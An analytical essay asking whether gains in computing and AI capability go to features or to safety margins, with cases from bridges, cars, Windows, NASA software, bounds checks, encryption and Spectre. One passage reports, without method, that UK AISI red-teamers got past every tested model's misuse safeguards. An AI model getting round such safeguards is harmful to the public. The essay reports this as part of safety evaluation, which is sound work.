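# Do capability gains get spent on features rather than on safety margins?

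## What does it mean to spend a capability gain, and how could anyone tell where it went?

When a technology improves, somebody decides what to do with the improvement. Suppose a processor becomes twice as fast. Its owner can run a richer program in the same time, run the old program more cheaply on half the machine, or run the old program at its old speed and use the idle half to check every result for errors. These uses compete, since a processor cycle that draws an animation cannot also check a sum. The claim that capability gains get spent on features rather than on safety margins is about which uses people usually choose. It is hard to test, partly because people who argue about it often measure different things.

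Capacity is what a technology can do per unit of cost or time, such as calculations per second for a chip or work done per dollar for an AI model. A capability gain is an increase in capacity that its owner can put to more than one use. A feature is a function, or an improvement in speed or convenience, that a user can notice and pay for. A lower price isn't quite a feature, but it uses part of the same gain.

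On the safety side, verification means checking before use, by testing or mathematical proof, that a system does what it should. Reliability is how consistently the system works in ordinary use, when parts wear out and users type odd things. Security is how well it works when someone is trying to break it. Most protective measures have an overhead, the extra computing, memory or time the system uses compared with an unprotected one.

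### The safety margin, from bridges to AI

A safety margin is the gap between the demands on a system and the level at which it or its safeguards would fail. The idea comes from structural engineering. If a bridge fails under a load of 250 tonnes and its builders expect at most 100, its safety factor is 2.5 (250 divided by 100) and its safety margin is 150 tonnes (250 minus 100). *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) likewise distinguishes a multiplicative reserve (the factor) from an additive one (the margin).

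Hansson (2010), in *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits*, defines the numerator of a safety factor as the greatest burden "not believed to cause damage". Engineers rarely know the true breaking point, so the reserve covers their ignorance as well as unusual loads. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, treat safety factors as a way to make decisions from incomplete data when people cannot, or will not, wait for more. Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found that toxicologists and engineers used such factors for similar problems, with no sign that either group had talked to the other.

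Software fits the picture less well. Most software failures have nothing to do with load, although a web server does have something like a breaking load, the number of requests per second at which it stops responding. A program with a bug mishandles a particular input however busy it is, and nobody can make it "twice as strong" against that input. The nearest equivalents of a margin are the number of separate things that must go wrong before harm follows and, for security, the effort an attack requires. Attackers buy faster computers too, so the same gain that could strengthen the defence can also increase the load on it.

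In AI, "safety margin" has several meanings. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, included safety reserves among four engineering strategies he applied to machine learning, alongside inherently safe design, failing safely and procedural safeguards. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the margin as the difference between a model's performance on its training data and its performance in the open world. Read literally, this reverses the usual meaning, because a larger difference is worse, unlike a larger margin on a bridge.

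The closest measure to an engineering safety margin, which compares strength with load, comes from people who attack models to test their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long experts need to get past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the expert time needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and the capabilities behind those safeguards had become more useful for misuse. Non-experts working with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. Strength and load both rose, but they are measured in different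 units, and nobody knows how to calculate a ratio between them.

The term has entered regulation anyway. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits companies that sign it to include a safety margin when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for the model improving after the assessment, for tests that missed some of its capabilities, and for people circumventing the safeguards. Companies must describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on the market. These are sensible allowances, but the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", with no unit and no minimum, so a reader might be unable to tell which of two compliant companies had the wider margin.

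### Share, amount and margin

People who ask whether a company "spends enough on safety" may mean any of three quantities, which can move in different directions at once. The safety share is the fraction of the company's resources that goes to safety. The absolute amount is that fraction multiplied by its total resources. The margin depends on how the resulting protection compares with the harm the system could do if it failed.

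Suppose a developer's capacity grows from 100 units to 1,000 while the share it devotes to safety falls from 10% to 5%, and the hazard also grows tenfold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safety share | 10% | 5% |
| Absolute amount for safety | 10 | 50 |
| Hazard | 1 | 10 |
| Protection per unit of hazard | 10 | 5 |

The developer can announce that it has multiplied its safety spending by five, and a critic can reply that safety's share has halved. Both claims are true, but they don't show whether anyone is safer. That depends on protection per unit of hazard, which has also halved, as the bottom row shows.

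The table's most direct evidence of where the gain went is the share of new units spent on safety, which was 40 of 900, or about 4.4%.

The bottom row depends heavily on an assumption about how much the hazard grew. If the hazard had only tripled, 30 units would have kept protection constant, and the developer's 50 would have improved it despite the lower share. If the hazard had grown thirtyfold, keeping protection constant would have taken 300 units, or 30% of all capacity, and even a steady 10% share would have fallen far short. You can tell which way protection is moving from the share alone only when the hazard grows exactly in step with capacity.

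Effectiveness matters too. Written out, the bottom row is

protection per unit of hazard = (share × capacity × effectiveness) ÷ hazard,

and the table quietly holds effectiveness at one. If better methods let each unit of safety work do twice as much, the 50 units do the work of 100 and protection holds steady. Some safety work also gets cheaper with scale, since a proof that a piece of code is correct covers every copy of it. And the whole calculation counts inputs. A developer can put 50 units into tests that miss the actual danger, in which case the true margin hasn't moved at all.

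### Why nobody can look up the answer

Ideally, we could trace a gain using a record of how much of it went to features and how much to safety. Nobody has kept such a record for software or AI. The records for cars come closer, and they show what can be learned this way.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Highlights of the Automotive Trends Report* tracks the fuel economy, power and weight of new American vehicles since 1975. Fuel economy rose quickly until the early 1980s, while power and weight fell. Over the next twenty years, power and weight rose and fuel economy slipped. Since 2004, all three have generally risen. The industry therefore divided its engineering progress differently in each period.

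Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, estimated how much of the improvement in car technology went into fuel economy. Using data on nearly every model sold in the United States between 1980 and 2006, the study related each vehicle's fuel economy to its weight, horsepower and torque, with a separate term for each year. The yearly terms capture how much further a car of unchanged weight and power could go on a gallon as technology improved. By this estimate, fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% over the period if weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels, but it rose by 15%. Roughly a quarter of the possible improvement went into fuel economy, and the rest went into heavier and more powerful vehicles.

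The question about safety should be asked the same way, by working out how wide the margin could have become if features had stayed the same, then comparing that with the margin people got. The method has limits even for cars. It could count extra spending on engine technology as technical progress, though Knittel tested for this and judged the bias small. Fuel economy also isn't a safety margin, and added weight is ambiguous, since a car can be heavier because it is bigger or because it has airbags and a stiffer frame. According to the EPA, every vehicle type except pickups has more than doubled its fuel economy since 1975, but buyers shifted toward less efficient types, which offset some of the benefit. Software could show the same pattern, with each kind of program getting safer while people move to riskier kinds.

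Even with good records, it would be hard to classify spending that serves both features and safety. Google has been writing more and more of its Android operating system in Rust, a programming language built for memory safety, which guarantees that a program cannot read or write memory it should not touch. (Programmers can suspend some of the checks in marked sections, about 4% of Android's Rust code.) In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reports about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines in Android's older C and C++ code. In roughly five million lines of Rust, Google had found one, and fixed it before release. An estimate based on a single flaw is shaky, but the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion that the Rust code has far fewer of these flaws.

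The same switch made programmers faster. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and Google had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, which makes the comparison fairer, although nobody assigned projects to languages at random. A finance department could book the whole programme as productivity and report a safety share of zero, or book all of it as security. Vander Stoep also ends the post hoping that safer code will let Google take back some of the performance it once gave up for security, so a gain in safety can itself be spent on something else.

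Nuclear power offers a clear example of this. From 1974, American rules required plant owners who used the standard method to analyse their emergency cooling as if the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power when the accident began. The extra 2% allowed for errors in measuring power, among other things. Better instruments for measuring water flow later let owners determine the reactor's power more accurately. Travers (2000), in *Final Rule*, recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let owners with better instruments assume a smaller allowance. Owners could keep the full 2% or apply to run the reactor at higher power. With a measurement error of 0.6%, a plant can raise its power by 1.4% and still be at about 102% of the old level in the worst case.

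Many owners used better measurement to raise power. NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists 73 such increases between 1999 and 2021, each below 2%. Owners who kept the wider allowance would not appear in the list, so it cannot give the proportion. The regulator thought these plants had not spent their safety margin, because the analysis kept many other cautious assumptions, such as adding 20% to the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown. On that view, safety was unchanged and the whole benefit of better measurement went to output. Two details raise a little doubt about this. The NRC searched the record of the 1974 rule and could not find a clear basis for the 2%, so it had to infer that the figure covered only measurement error. And at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, the owner won approval for an increase in January 2004 but asked to reverse it four months later, before using it,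 after learning that the new flow meter might not be accurate enough.

### What would count as evidence

The weakest form of the claim, that some of each gain goes to something other than safety, is nearly trivial. It is true of a developer that always gives safety 10%, and few people would object to that. Putting a gain into features isn't necessarily a bad choice either. A photo editor that crashes once a month does little harm, and its users may well prefer new filters to a proof of correctness. The claim is more interesting if it means that safety receives a smaller share of the gain than it had of the original capacity, and more interesting still if it means that the safety margin fails to keep up with the hazard.

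Evidence that gains go to features rather than safety margins would include a fall in the share of capacity spent on safety from one generation to the next, while the hazard grows at least as fast as capacity. It would also include makers leaving a protective measure switched off long after faster hardware has made its overhead trivial. Shorter testing periods for more powerful products would count too, unless the tests had improved enough to make up for it. So would a habit of trimming reserves whenever better measurement permits it, as the reactor owners did, especially where no regulator checks what remains.

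The best evidence against the claim would be makers who turn on resource-intensive protections unprompted once they have the resources, or who lose sales by holding back a finished product until its safeguards are ready. If they do so only when a law, a lawsuit or a large customer forces them, that shows gains can be moved toward safety, but also suggests where they would otherwise have gone. Failure rates that fall faster than use and hazard grow would be strong evidence against the claim, whatever the motive. A rise in the absolute amount spent on safety is very weak evidence by itself, since we would expect it from almost any company growing tenfold.

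A record without failures doesn't by itself show how wide a safety margin is. A bridge that has stood for thirty years may have a wide margin, or it may never have carried a truck heavy enough to bring it down. Near misses help distinguish the two cases. Deliberate attacks on a safeguard help more, because the testers keep going until it fails and record how long that took.

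## Where did fifty years of faster hardware go?

Few technologies have gained as much capacity for as long as computer hardware. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his estimate to a doubling every two years, or about 41% a year, which became known as Moore's law. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so for about three decades processors got faster as they gained transistors. Intel's 8086 processor (1978) had 29,000 transistors and ran at 5 million cycles per second. Its Core 2 Duo (2006) had 10,000 times as many transistors and ran 586 times as fast.

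James Larus, then a researcher at Microsoft, called the combined improvement "Moore's Dividend" and tried to work out how software had used it. He gave a first account in *Spending Moore's Dividend* (2008) and revised some of the figures in a 2009 article with the same title. On a standard set of test programs, the fastest single-processor PCs improved 52-fold in a decade. Nearly all of this came from hardware. Larus cites an estimate that compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, contribute only about 4% a year. Word processors did not become 52 times faster for their users over that decade.

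Larus describes a cycle in which faster processors let software companies add features, and the bigger programs needed bigger teams. Those teams had trouble keeping the programs in order, so they turned to higher-level languages, which hide the details of the machine, and to libraries of ready-made code. This made the programs slower, and slow, large programs gave customers a reason to want faster processors, which started the cycle again. No step in the cycle is aimed at safety, although many of the higher-level languages improve it by catching mistakes that older languages miss.

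### Did software really fill the space?

In a 1997 talk, Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer in the 1990s, gave four laws of software. The first is that "software is a gas", because it expands to fill its container. Coding Horror's *Software* summarises the other three: software grows until the speed of hardware limits it, people buy new hardware because their software requires it, and only human ambition and expectation limit software in the end.

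Myhrvold had counted lines of code to support this. In an interview with Brand (1995), in *The Physicist*, he said that Microsoft's Basic had grown from 4,000 lines in 1975 to perhaps half a million, and Word from 27,000 lines in its first version to about 2 million. He concluded that software had grown even faster than Moore's law. His figures don't quite support that. Basic doubled every 2.9 years, and Word, counting from 1982, doubled every 2.1 years, which is roughly the pace of Moore's law. In the 1997 talk, Myhrvold gave a rate of 33.9% a year for Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for businesses, which is also below the 41% of Moore's law. Web browsers, then very new, grew much faster, at 221% a year.

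Larus found that Windows had quadrupled in size in the three years between Windows 3.1 and Windows 95, but no company can expand its software that fast for long without hiring programmers at the same rate. Soon after Myhrvold published his laws, the growth of Windows fell far behind that of processors. Windows Vista had 46% more lines of code than Windows XP, which was about five years older, while transistor counts grow nearly sixfold in five years if they double every two.

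The hardware that Windows needed grew much faster than its code. From Windows 3.1 to Vista, the processor speed and memory that Microsoft recommended grew at about the rate of Moore's law, and the recommended disk space grew faster. Larus inferred that the hardware gains had gone to much more than extra code, including richer data, more layers between the programmer and the hardware, and less careful tuning.

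A recommended configuration is partly a business decision, so it isn't a clean measurement. Larus points out that Microsoft's developers had reason to push the minimum up, while its marketers wanted it low so that more people could buy the product. The Register (1998), a technology news site, suggested more bluntly that Microsoft liked big code because it forced users to buy new computers. Myhrvold comes close to admitting the effect in his third law. But the wish to sell new computers can't be the whole explanation, because Linux, a free operating system developed without that motive, grew in much the same pattern. Its fastest-growing part in the 1990s was its drivers, the code that adds features by letting it work with more kinds of printer, disk and network card.

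### What the extra cycles did

Larus's best example is the Windows print spooler, the program that prepares documents and queues them for the printer. Its design in 2008 was still similar to the one in Windows 95, so why didn't it run 50 times faster? Oliver Foehr, a Microsoft developer, estimated the reasons:

- The image of a page had grown from 1 megabyte to 96, because printers had moved from 300 dots per inch at one bit per dot to 600 dots per inch in full colour.
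- Printer drivers had taken on new work, such as colour management, which cost about a factor of two.
- New code in the system, "most notably improved security and notification", cost a factor of between 1.5 and 4, depending on the task.
- Memory hadn't kept up with processors, so the processor spent more of its time waiting for data.

The last item is a part of the dividend that never reached anyone. The third is the closest Larus comes to measuring how much of the dividend security used in an everyday program, but it combines security with notifications.

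Larus also wrote a program that only displays "Hello World" in two languages. The version in C, which dates from the 1970s, kept about 1.4 megabytes of memory in use, while the version in C#, a newer language, kept about 6.8. The C# version needed 4.7 to 5.2 times as much memory, depending on which of two build methods he used. Part of the extra memory goes to safety, since C# manages memory for the programmer and so prevents many of the errors that Google later moved to Rust to avoid. Larus didn't consider the extra memory a waste, because C# makes programming faster and less error-prone.

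In this small test, displaying the program's message in a pop-up window added far more computation than switching to a language that made errors less likely. Larus found that a window took 20.7 times as much computation as plain text in C++ and 30.6 times as much in C#. Switching from C++ to the safer C# multiplied the computation by only 1.5 for plain text and 2.2 for a window.

Some of the added capacity went to overhead that nobody chose as a feature. A team studying an IBM business application found that converting a single date from one format to another took 268 procedure calls and created 70 temporary objects. Programmers had assembled general-purpose components, each reasonable by itself, and the machine was fast enough that no one had to examine the overhead. Larus notes that programmers usually put off tuning until a program is nearly finished, and stop once it runs acceptably on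 an ordinary machine, even if it uses twice the resources it needs. If everyone works this way, each release uses up whatever capacity the chip makers have added.

The clearest figure for safety alone comes from Singularity, an experimental operating system at Microsoft Research. Its programs checked that each use of an array (a numbered row of stored items) stayed within the array, and that each pointer led to something. These checks made programs take about 4.5% longer to run. When processors were improving by 40% a year, they made up that slowdown in about seven weeks.

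| What used the capacity | Size of the effect | Does it include any safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper, full-colour printing | 96 times the data per page | No |
| A pop-up window instead of plain text | 20.7 to 30.6 times the computation | No |
| C# instead of C | 4.7 to 5.2 times the memory | Some |
| New code affecting the print spooler | 1.5 to 4 times the work | Some, mixed with notifications |
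| Array and pointer checks in Singularity | 4.5% more time | Yes, all of it |

You can't add these rows up because they use different units and come from different programs. Larus also probably chose some of them because they were striking. He writes that it is hard to say where the dividend went because "no one systematically measures changing resource consumption", and he offers his explanations as hypotheses for others to test. Comparing two releases of a program is little help because so many things change between them. Public benchmarks had compared versions of Microsoft Office, but Larus thought their methods were too opaque to interpret. Without records like those Knittel had for cars, we can only guess what percentage of Moore's dividend went to safety.

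Around 2004, heat stopped chip makers from raising clock speeds much further, so they began using the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Larus expected this change to make software companies tune their code again and drop old features. He also suggested that one processor could run monitoring code while the others ran the program, which is close to having the idle half of a machine check the other half's work.

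### Wirth's complaint and Parnas's reply

Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed the language Pascal, thought software wasted much of the gain from faster hardware. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), he argued that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. People call this Wirth's law, although Wirth credited the saying to his colleague Martin Reiser. Wirth blamed fast hardware, which made bulky software tolerable, and customers who couldn't tell essential features from merely pleasant ones. He offered Oberon as evidence that software could be leaner. It was a complete workstation system that he and his colleagues had built to run on a fraction of the usual memory and processing power.

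Read literally, Wirth's law means that ordinary tasks should take longer every year. Larus's examples fit a milder version, in which software used up most of the speed-up but gave users something in return, whether or not they wanted it.

In *Why software jewels are rare*, David Parnas (1996) mostly defended the features that Wirth had called frills. Parnas, a software engineer, admired Wirth's work and disliked most commercial code, but he thought Wirth had no workable test for separating essentials from frills. Wirth had listed icons and overlapping windows among the frills. Parnas found overlapping windows very useful, and thought icons mattered to people who had to switch tasks all day because of interruptions. He wrote that most customers choose a more useful program over an elegant one.

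Compatibility takes up space too, because people want a new program to open their old files and work with the printers they own. When Parnas asked Wirth for an English version of one of his papers, Wirth offered to post a readable paper copy or e-mail the plain text. Most of their colleagues could already exchange formatted documents over the network, using the sort of code a lean system leaves out. Parnas also pointed out that Oberon's designers had the advantage of starting late, after watching other teams make mistakes.

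Larus also defends the slow languages, arguing that nobody could have built modern software with the hand-crafted methods that suited machines with 4 kilobytes of memory. Higher-level languages and libraries make large programs practical by using more processor time to save programmers' time. This is a good argument for abstraction, but it doesn't show that the programs had to be so large.

With support from the US Navy, Parnas's team tried to rewrite the flight software of the A-7E attack aircraft so that it would be cleanly structured and easy to change. They had to use the existing computer, which had very little memory and an awkward design, and they never got a clean version running on it. The old software fit because its programmers had assigned the processor's few storage slots by hand and hadn't tried to make the code portable. A bigger computer might well have let the team finish.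 Spare hardware can therefore make room for software that people find easier to understand and check, if its owners want to use it that way.

Parnas doubted that a language could prevent programming errors, and compared the idea to a knife that cuts meat but not hands. Google's experience with Rust is strong evidence that he was wrong, or at least too pessimistic, about memory errors.

Extra size also harms security in ways that users can't see, though neither man was writing mainly about security. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024), a tribute written after Wirth's death, criticizes 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs and simple products that pull in 1,600 outside components of unknown origin. It blames poor security on both the quality and the amount of code. If that is right, a feature can reduce the safety margin even when nobody takes anything away from safety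 work, because it gives attackers more code to search for flaws.

### Web pages since 2015

Larus's series for Windows ends with Vista, but there is a longer one for web pages. HTTP Archive's *Page Weight* measures how much data a browser must download to show a page, across millions of sites. The median mobile home page tripled in size, from 845 kilobytes in July 2015 to 2.56 megabytes in July 2025. The median desktop home page roughly doubled, to 2.86 megabytes. Conffab's *The Performance Inequality Gap, 2026* quotes the web developer Alex Russell comparing the median mobile page with the video game *Doom*, which is now smaller, at 2.48 mebibytes.

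The median mobile home page in 2025 included 911 kilobytes of images and 632 kilobytes of JavaScript, the code that runs in the visitor's browser. The median mobile page had 251 kilobytes of JavaScript (measured after unpacking) that the browser never used while loading the page.

A threefold increase in page size over ten years is about 12% a year, much slower than if pages had grown to use all the capacity that Moore's law added. Download speeds and cheap phones probably limit page sizes more than transistor counts do. The series would also miss protections that run inside the browser itself, so it shows that features grew but not whether safety did too.

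### Spacecraft, where bugs are expensive

Myhrvold told Brand that if you offered people a choice between a flawless 1982 copy of Word and a new one with "cool new stuff" and a few bugs, they would always take the new one. He added that he wouldn't want to be on a plane that ran on the latest release. If makers spend gains on features only because a crash in a word processor is a small nuisance, we should see a different pattern in systems where a crash can end a mission.

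*NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (Dvorak, 2009), undertaken after software problems on several missions, reports that the software aboard spacecraft had grown about tenfold every ten years since the late 1960s. Apollo flew with 8,500 lines of code in 1968, the Space Shuttle with 470,000 in 1980, and the International Space Station with 1.5 million. Among robotic craft, the Viking missions to Mars had 5,000 lines in 1975, and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter had 545,000 in 2005. Software's role in military aircraft also grew, from 8% of the functions available to the pilot of an F-4 in 1960 to 80% in an F-22 in 2000.

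The tenfold rate is less reliable than it looks because the robotic series starts with Mariner 6, which had only 30 lines of code. Such a small starting point exaggerates later growth. Measured from Viking, the growth is nearer fivefold per decade, and the last three robotic missions in the series, from 2003 to 2005, had almost the same amount of code. As with Windows, the hardware grew much faster than the code. Even a tenfold increase per decade is slower than Moore's law, which gives about 32-fold. NASA expected its Orion capsule to have over 100 times as much code as Apollo, running on computers with thousands of times the speed and memory.

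Three of the NASA centres and partner laboratories showed no growth trend in code size. At the Goddard Space Flight Center, missions between 1997 and 2009 ranged from 28,400 to 149,500 lines of code, with no steady rise. Goddard's engineers weren't surprised, because many of their science missions were alike. But they expected much more software on LISA, a planned observatory of three spacecraft flying in formation, because it needed twice as many control modes, sensors and moving parts. This doesn't fit well with the idea that "software is a gas", because the amount of code at Goddard seems to have depended on what the mission had to do, regardless of how much the computer could hold.

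Where missions did become more ambitious, engineers had good reasons to put the new functions in software. A spacecraft landing on Mars can't wait for instructions, since a radio signal takes minutes to arrive. Many craft are out of contact for hours or days and must make decisions alone. Others collect more data than they can send home. When the main antenna on the Jupiter probe Galileo failed, engineers used software to compress its data so that a weaker antenna could send it. Microprocessors had also become so capable and light, and used so little power, that software was usually the most practical place to add a function.

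Some of those functions were safety measures. Fault protection, the software that detects a failure and puts the craft into a safe state, made up a sizable part of flight code. Planned additions included software to steer a lander away from hazards. So NASA did use some of its gain for protection, much more visibly than the makers of word processors did. But fault protection is among the hardest code to specify and test, and it mostly guarded against broken hardware. Dvorak found that engineers had given less attention to protecting spacecraft from errors in their own software.

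The number of those errors grows with the amount of code. Dvorak roughly estimates that a good team with a very good process leaves about one defect per thousand lines after all testing, and that an exceptional process leaves one per ten thousand. A million lines would then contain 1,000 defects, or 100 with the exceptional process. At one defect per thousand lines, Apollo's 8,500 lines would have had eight or nine, so a million-line program built with the exceptional process would still launch with more than ten times as many. Most defects would be harmless, but Dvorak expected about nine of the 1,000 to be potentially fatal to the mission.

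This is only a thought experiment, and NASA's testing may do better than the general rates. The agency couldn't check because its centres didn't collect defect figures consistently.

Dvorak did find a cheap use of computing power in static analysis tools, which search a program's source code for errors without running it. They can find problems in minutes that might take weeks to find by ordinary testing. They run on computers on the ground, so they aren't limited by the slow processors aboard a spacecraft. By 2009 the commercial tools were mature and effective but not widely used. Managers short of time and money tended to cut any work other than writing code.

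## When was spare hardware spent on security and reliability?

The analysis tools that NASA's managers neglected ran on ground computers before launch. Many other protections run inside the product and use some of its speed or memory whenever it runs. Several of these are now standard in phones, browsers and data centres, and they are the strongest evidence against the idea that all capability gains go to features. But makers adopted them at very different times, and the one with the least overhead was among the slowest to arrive.

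### Array-bound checks

Singularity's array checks were a late example of an old protection, the bounds check, which stops a program if an item's number, or subscript, falls outside the array. Without it, a program that tries to use the twelfth item in a ten-item array may read or overwrite nearby memory. Attackers use such errors to steal data or take over a machine.

In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Tony Hoare (1980) described a compiler he had designed for Elliott Brothers, a British computer maker, which delivered it in 1963. Programs compiled with it ran slower because they checked every array subscript against its upper and lower limits each time they used one. Many years later, the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to turn off the checks. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often subscript errors occurred in real use. Hoare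 noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users still hadn't learned this lesson in 1980. He added that leaving out such a precaution would long have been illegal in any respectable branch of engineering.

The same customers wanted to loosen another protection. The compiler's language, ALGOL 60, made programmers declare each variable before using it, which lets a compiler catch a misspelled name. In 1963 Hoare passed the customers' request for a looser rule to the working group in charge of the language. The group refused, and Hoare eventually agreed with its decision. Programmers had to write the declarations themselves, whereas the computer checked subscripts for them.

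Hoare thought that programmers with more computing power than they needed could nearly always use the surplus to make a program simpler and more reliable. But on his next project, his team planned so much new software for Elliott's 503 computer that it left no room in main memory for customers' programs. The company abandoned the project after more than thirty person-years of work.

Bell Labs developed C in the early 1970s without bounds checks. A C function that receives an array gets its address but not its length, so the compiler often has no limit to check against. C and its successor C++ nevertheless became the usual languages for operating systems and browsers. The danger was public by 1988, when the Morris worm spread across the early internet, partly by overflowing an array in a C program.

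In a 2024 paper, Bjarne Stroustrup, who designed C++, defended the omission of subscript checks. He wrote that checking every subscript was too slow where raw performance mattered, and that in many applications it still is. But he also described a protection whose overhead he considered insignificant. C++ programs can record each object's type, which helps programmers avoid treating one kind of object as another. Some people rejected this because they thought it used too much memory, so compilers offered a way to turn it off, and programmers turned to unchecked conversions that caused bugs. Stroustrup had estimated how much memory it used but never wrote the estimate up properly, and he thinks C++ might be in a better state if he had.

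Google has since measured the overhead of bounds checks on a very large scale. The ready-made containers in C++'s standard library, unlike plain C arrays, store their own length, so a "hardened" version of the library can check each access without anyone rewriting the programs that use it. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports that the company turned this version on in Chrome in 2022 and then made it the default on the servers behind Search, Gmail, YouTube and Maps. The average overhead was only 0.30%, partly because compilers remove any check they can prove unnecessary.

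The checks' 0.30% overhead was still a substantial amount of computing at Google's scale. Google also had to run the hardened library in its tests and fix hundreds of bugs it exposed before rolling it out across its servers over several months. The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some of them over a decade old, and crashes from invalid memory access fell by 30%. The checks also disrupted a mock attack by Google's security testers. A few components still run without them, as do a handful of speed-critical sections of code that Google reviews by hand.

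Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov (2025), in *Practical Security in Production*, add that Google worked with Apple on the library. Herb Sutter, a longtime leader of the C++ standards committee, reports that Apple's platforms use it too and that C++26, the new version of the language standard, includes a hardened library. C++26 therefore gives programmers a protection that Elliott's customers had about sixty years earlier.

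### Error-correcting memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, and a fault or a stray particle occasionally flips a bit. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits, each calculated from a different, overlapping group of data bits. When one bit flips, the pattern of mismatched check bits shows which bit it was, and the machine flips it back.

The overhead follows from counting. With *r* check bits there are 2^*r* possible combinations. To protect 64 bits of data, each of the 64 + *r* bits needs its own combination, and one more must mean "no error":

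2^*r* ≥ 64 + *r* + 1.

Correcting any single flipped bit in a 64-bit word takes seven check bits. The check bits need a different pattern for an error in each data or check bit, plus one for no error. Six check bits provide only 64 of the 71 patterns they would need, while seven provide 128 and need 72. An eighth lets the machine detect two flipped bits, although it can't repair them. Eight check bits for every 64 bits of data require 12.5% more memory.

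In 1950, Richard Hamming of Bell Labs published a method of using extra bits to correct errors in data. Error-correcting memory has long been standard in servers, but most laptops and desktops lack it. For years Intel left support for it out of most of its desktop processors and reserved it for more expensive lines, so a buyer willing to pay for the extra memory might also have needed a different processor and motherboard.

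Error-correcting memory needs 12.5% more bits in both laptops and servers, so the overhead can't explain why servers usually have it and most laptops don't. A company running thousands of servers sees flipped bits regularly, can count them, and has to answer to customers whose data is corrupted. Someone whose laptop crashes once a year has no way of knowing whether a flipped bit caused it.

DDR5 memory, on sale since about 2021, corrects some errors inside each chip, even in cheap computers. Manufacturers needed this partly because smaller, denser memory cells fail more often, so some of the protection only offsets the extra failures that come with fitting more memory on a chip. It also doesn't correct errors that occur on the way to the processor.

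### Web encryption

HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website so that nobody on the same network can read or alter it. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, and for years sites used it mainly for payments and passwords. Most of the computation happens in the handshake at the start of a connection, when the site proves its identity with a certificate and the two computers agree on a secret key. The handshake uses a slow kind of cryptography, and encrypting the pages afterwards takes much less computation.

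When visits to a site are short, the computation for each HTTPS handshake serves only a few pages. In July 2008 the security researcher Steven Bellovin told a network operators' mailing list about a competent designer who wanted to use HTTPS but couldn't, because the total cost of his system would have risen tenfold. Sam (2008), who replied on the list, handled the encryption with special hardware in front of the web servers.

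Two years later Adam Langley published the first figures from Google in *Overclocking SSL* (2010). In January 2010 Gmail had begun encrypting everything for all its users, who previously had to turn encryption on themselves. Google added no machines or special hardware for this. Encryption took less than 1% of the processor load on the servers that users connected to, less than 10 kilobytes of memory per connection and less than 2% of network traffic. Langley thought encryption might have taken a lot of computing power ten years earlier but no longer did.

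Both accounts can be true. People keep Gmail open for hours, so one handshake covers a lot of use, and about half of the browsers connecting to Google could resume an earlier session and skip the slow part of the handshake. Google had also patched its encryption software to cut memory use per connection from about 50 kilobytes to about 5. But Facebook also found ordinary processors fast enough for heavy encrypted traffic, according to Is TLS Fast Yet, a website about the speed of encryption.

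Gmail's switch was close to unprompted, which would count against the claim, but Google announced it on the same day it disclosed an attack aimed at the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists.

Encryption already took little computing power in 2010, but most of the web stayed unencrypted for years afterwards. Delay was part of the reason, since a full handshake added two round trips between browser and server before a page could load. Certificates were another obstacle, because the owner of a small site had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it, and a faster processor helped with none of that. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation helped to found, began offering the public free certificates, with software that installs and renews them automatically. In 2018 Chrome began labelling all unencrypted pages "not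 secure". Encrypted connections grew from a minority of page loads in 2015 to a large majority by 2020.

### Spectre, Meltdown and the price of isolation

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of processor flaws that came from a method chip designers had used since the 1990s to make processors faster. Memory is slow, so a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them while it waits. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded work may already have copied data into the processor's cache, a small store of fast memory. A program can detect what is in the cache by timing its own memory reads, and from that work out data it has no permission to see.

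In a Spectre attack, the attacker makes the processor act on a wrong prediction and access secret data. In a Meltdown attack, the processor briefly carries out a forbidden read before blocking it. Designers hadn't knowingly weakened the separation between programs, and speed tests could not have revealed that they had. Part of what everyone had counted as a pure gain in capacity had used up some of the safety margin.

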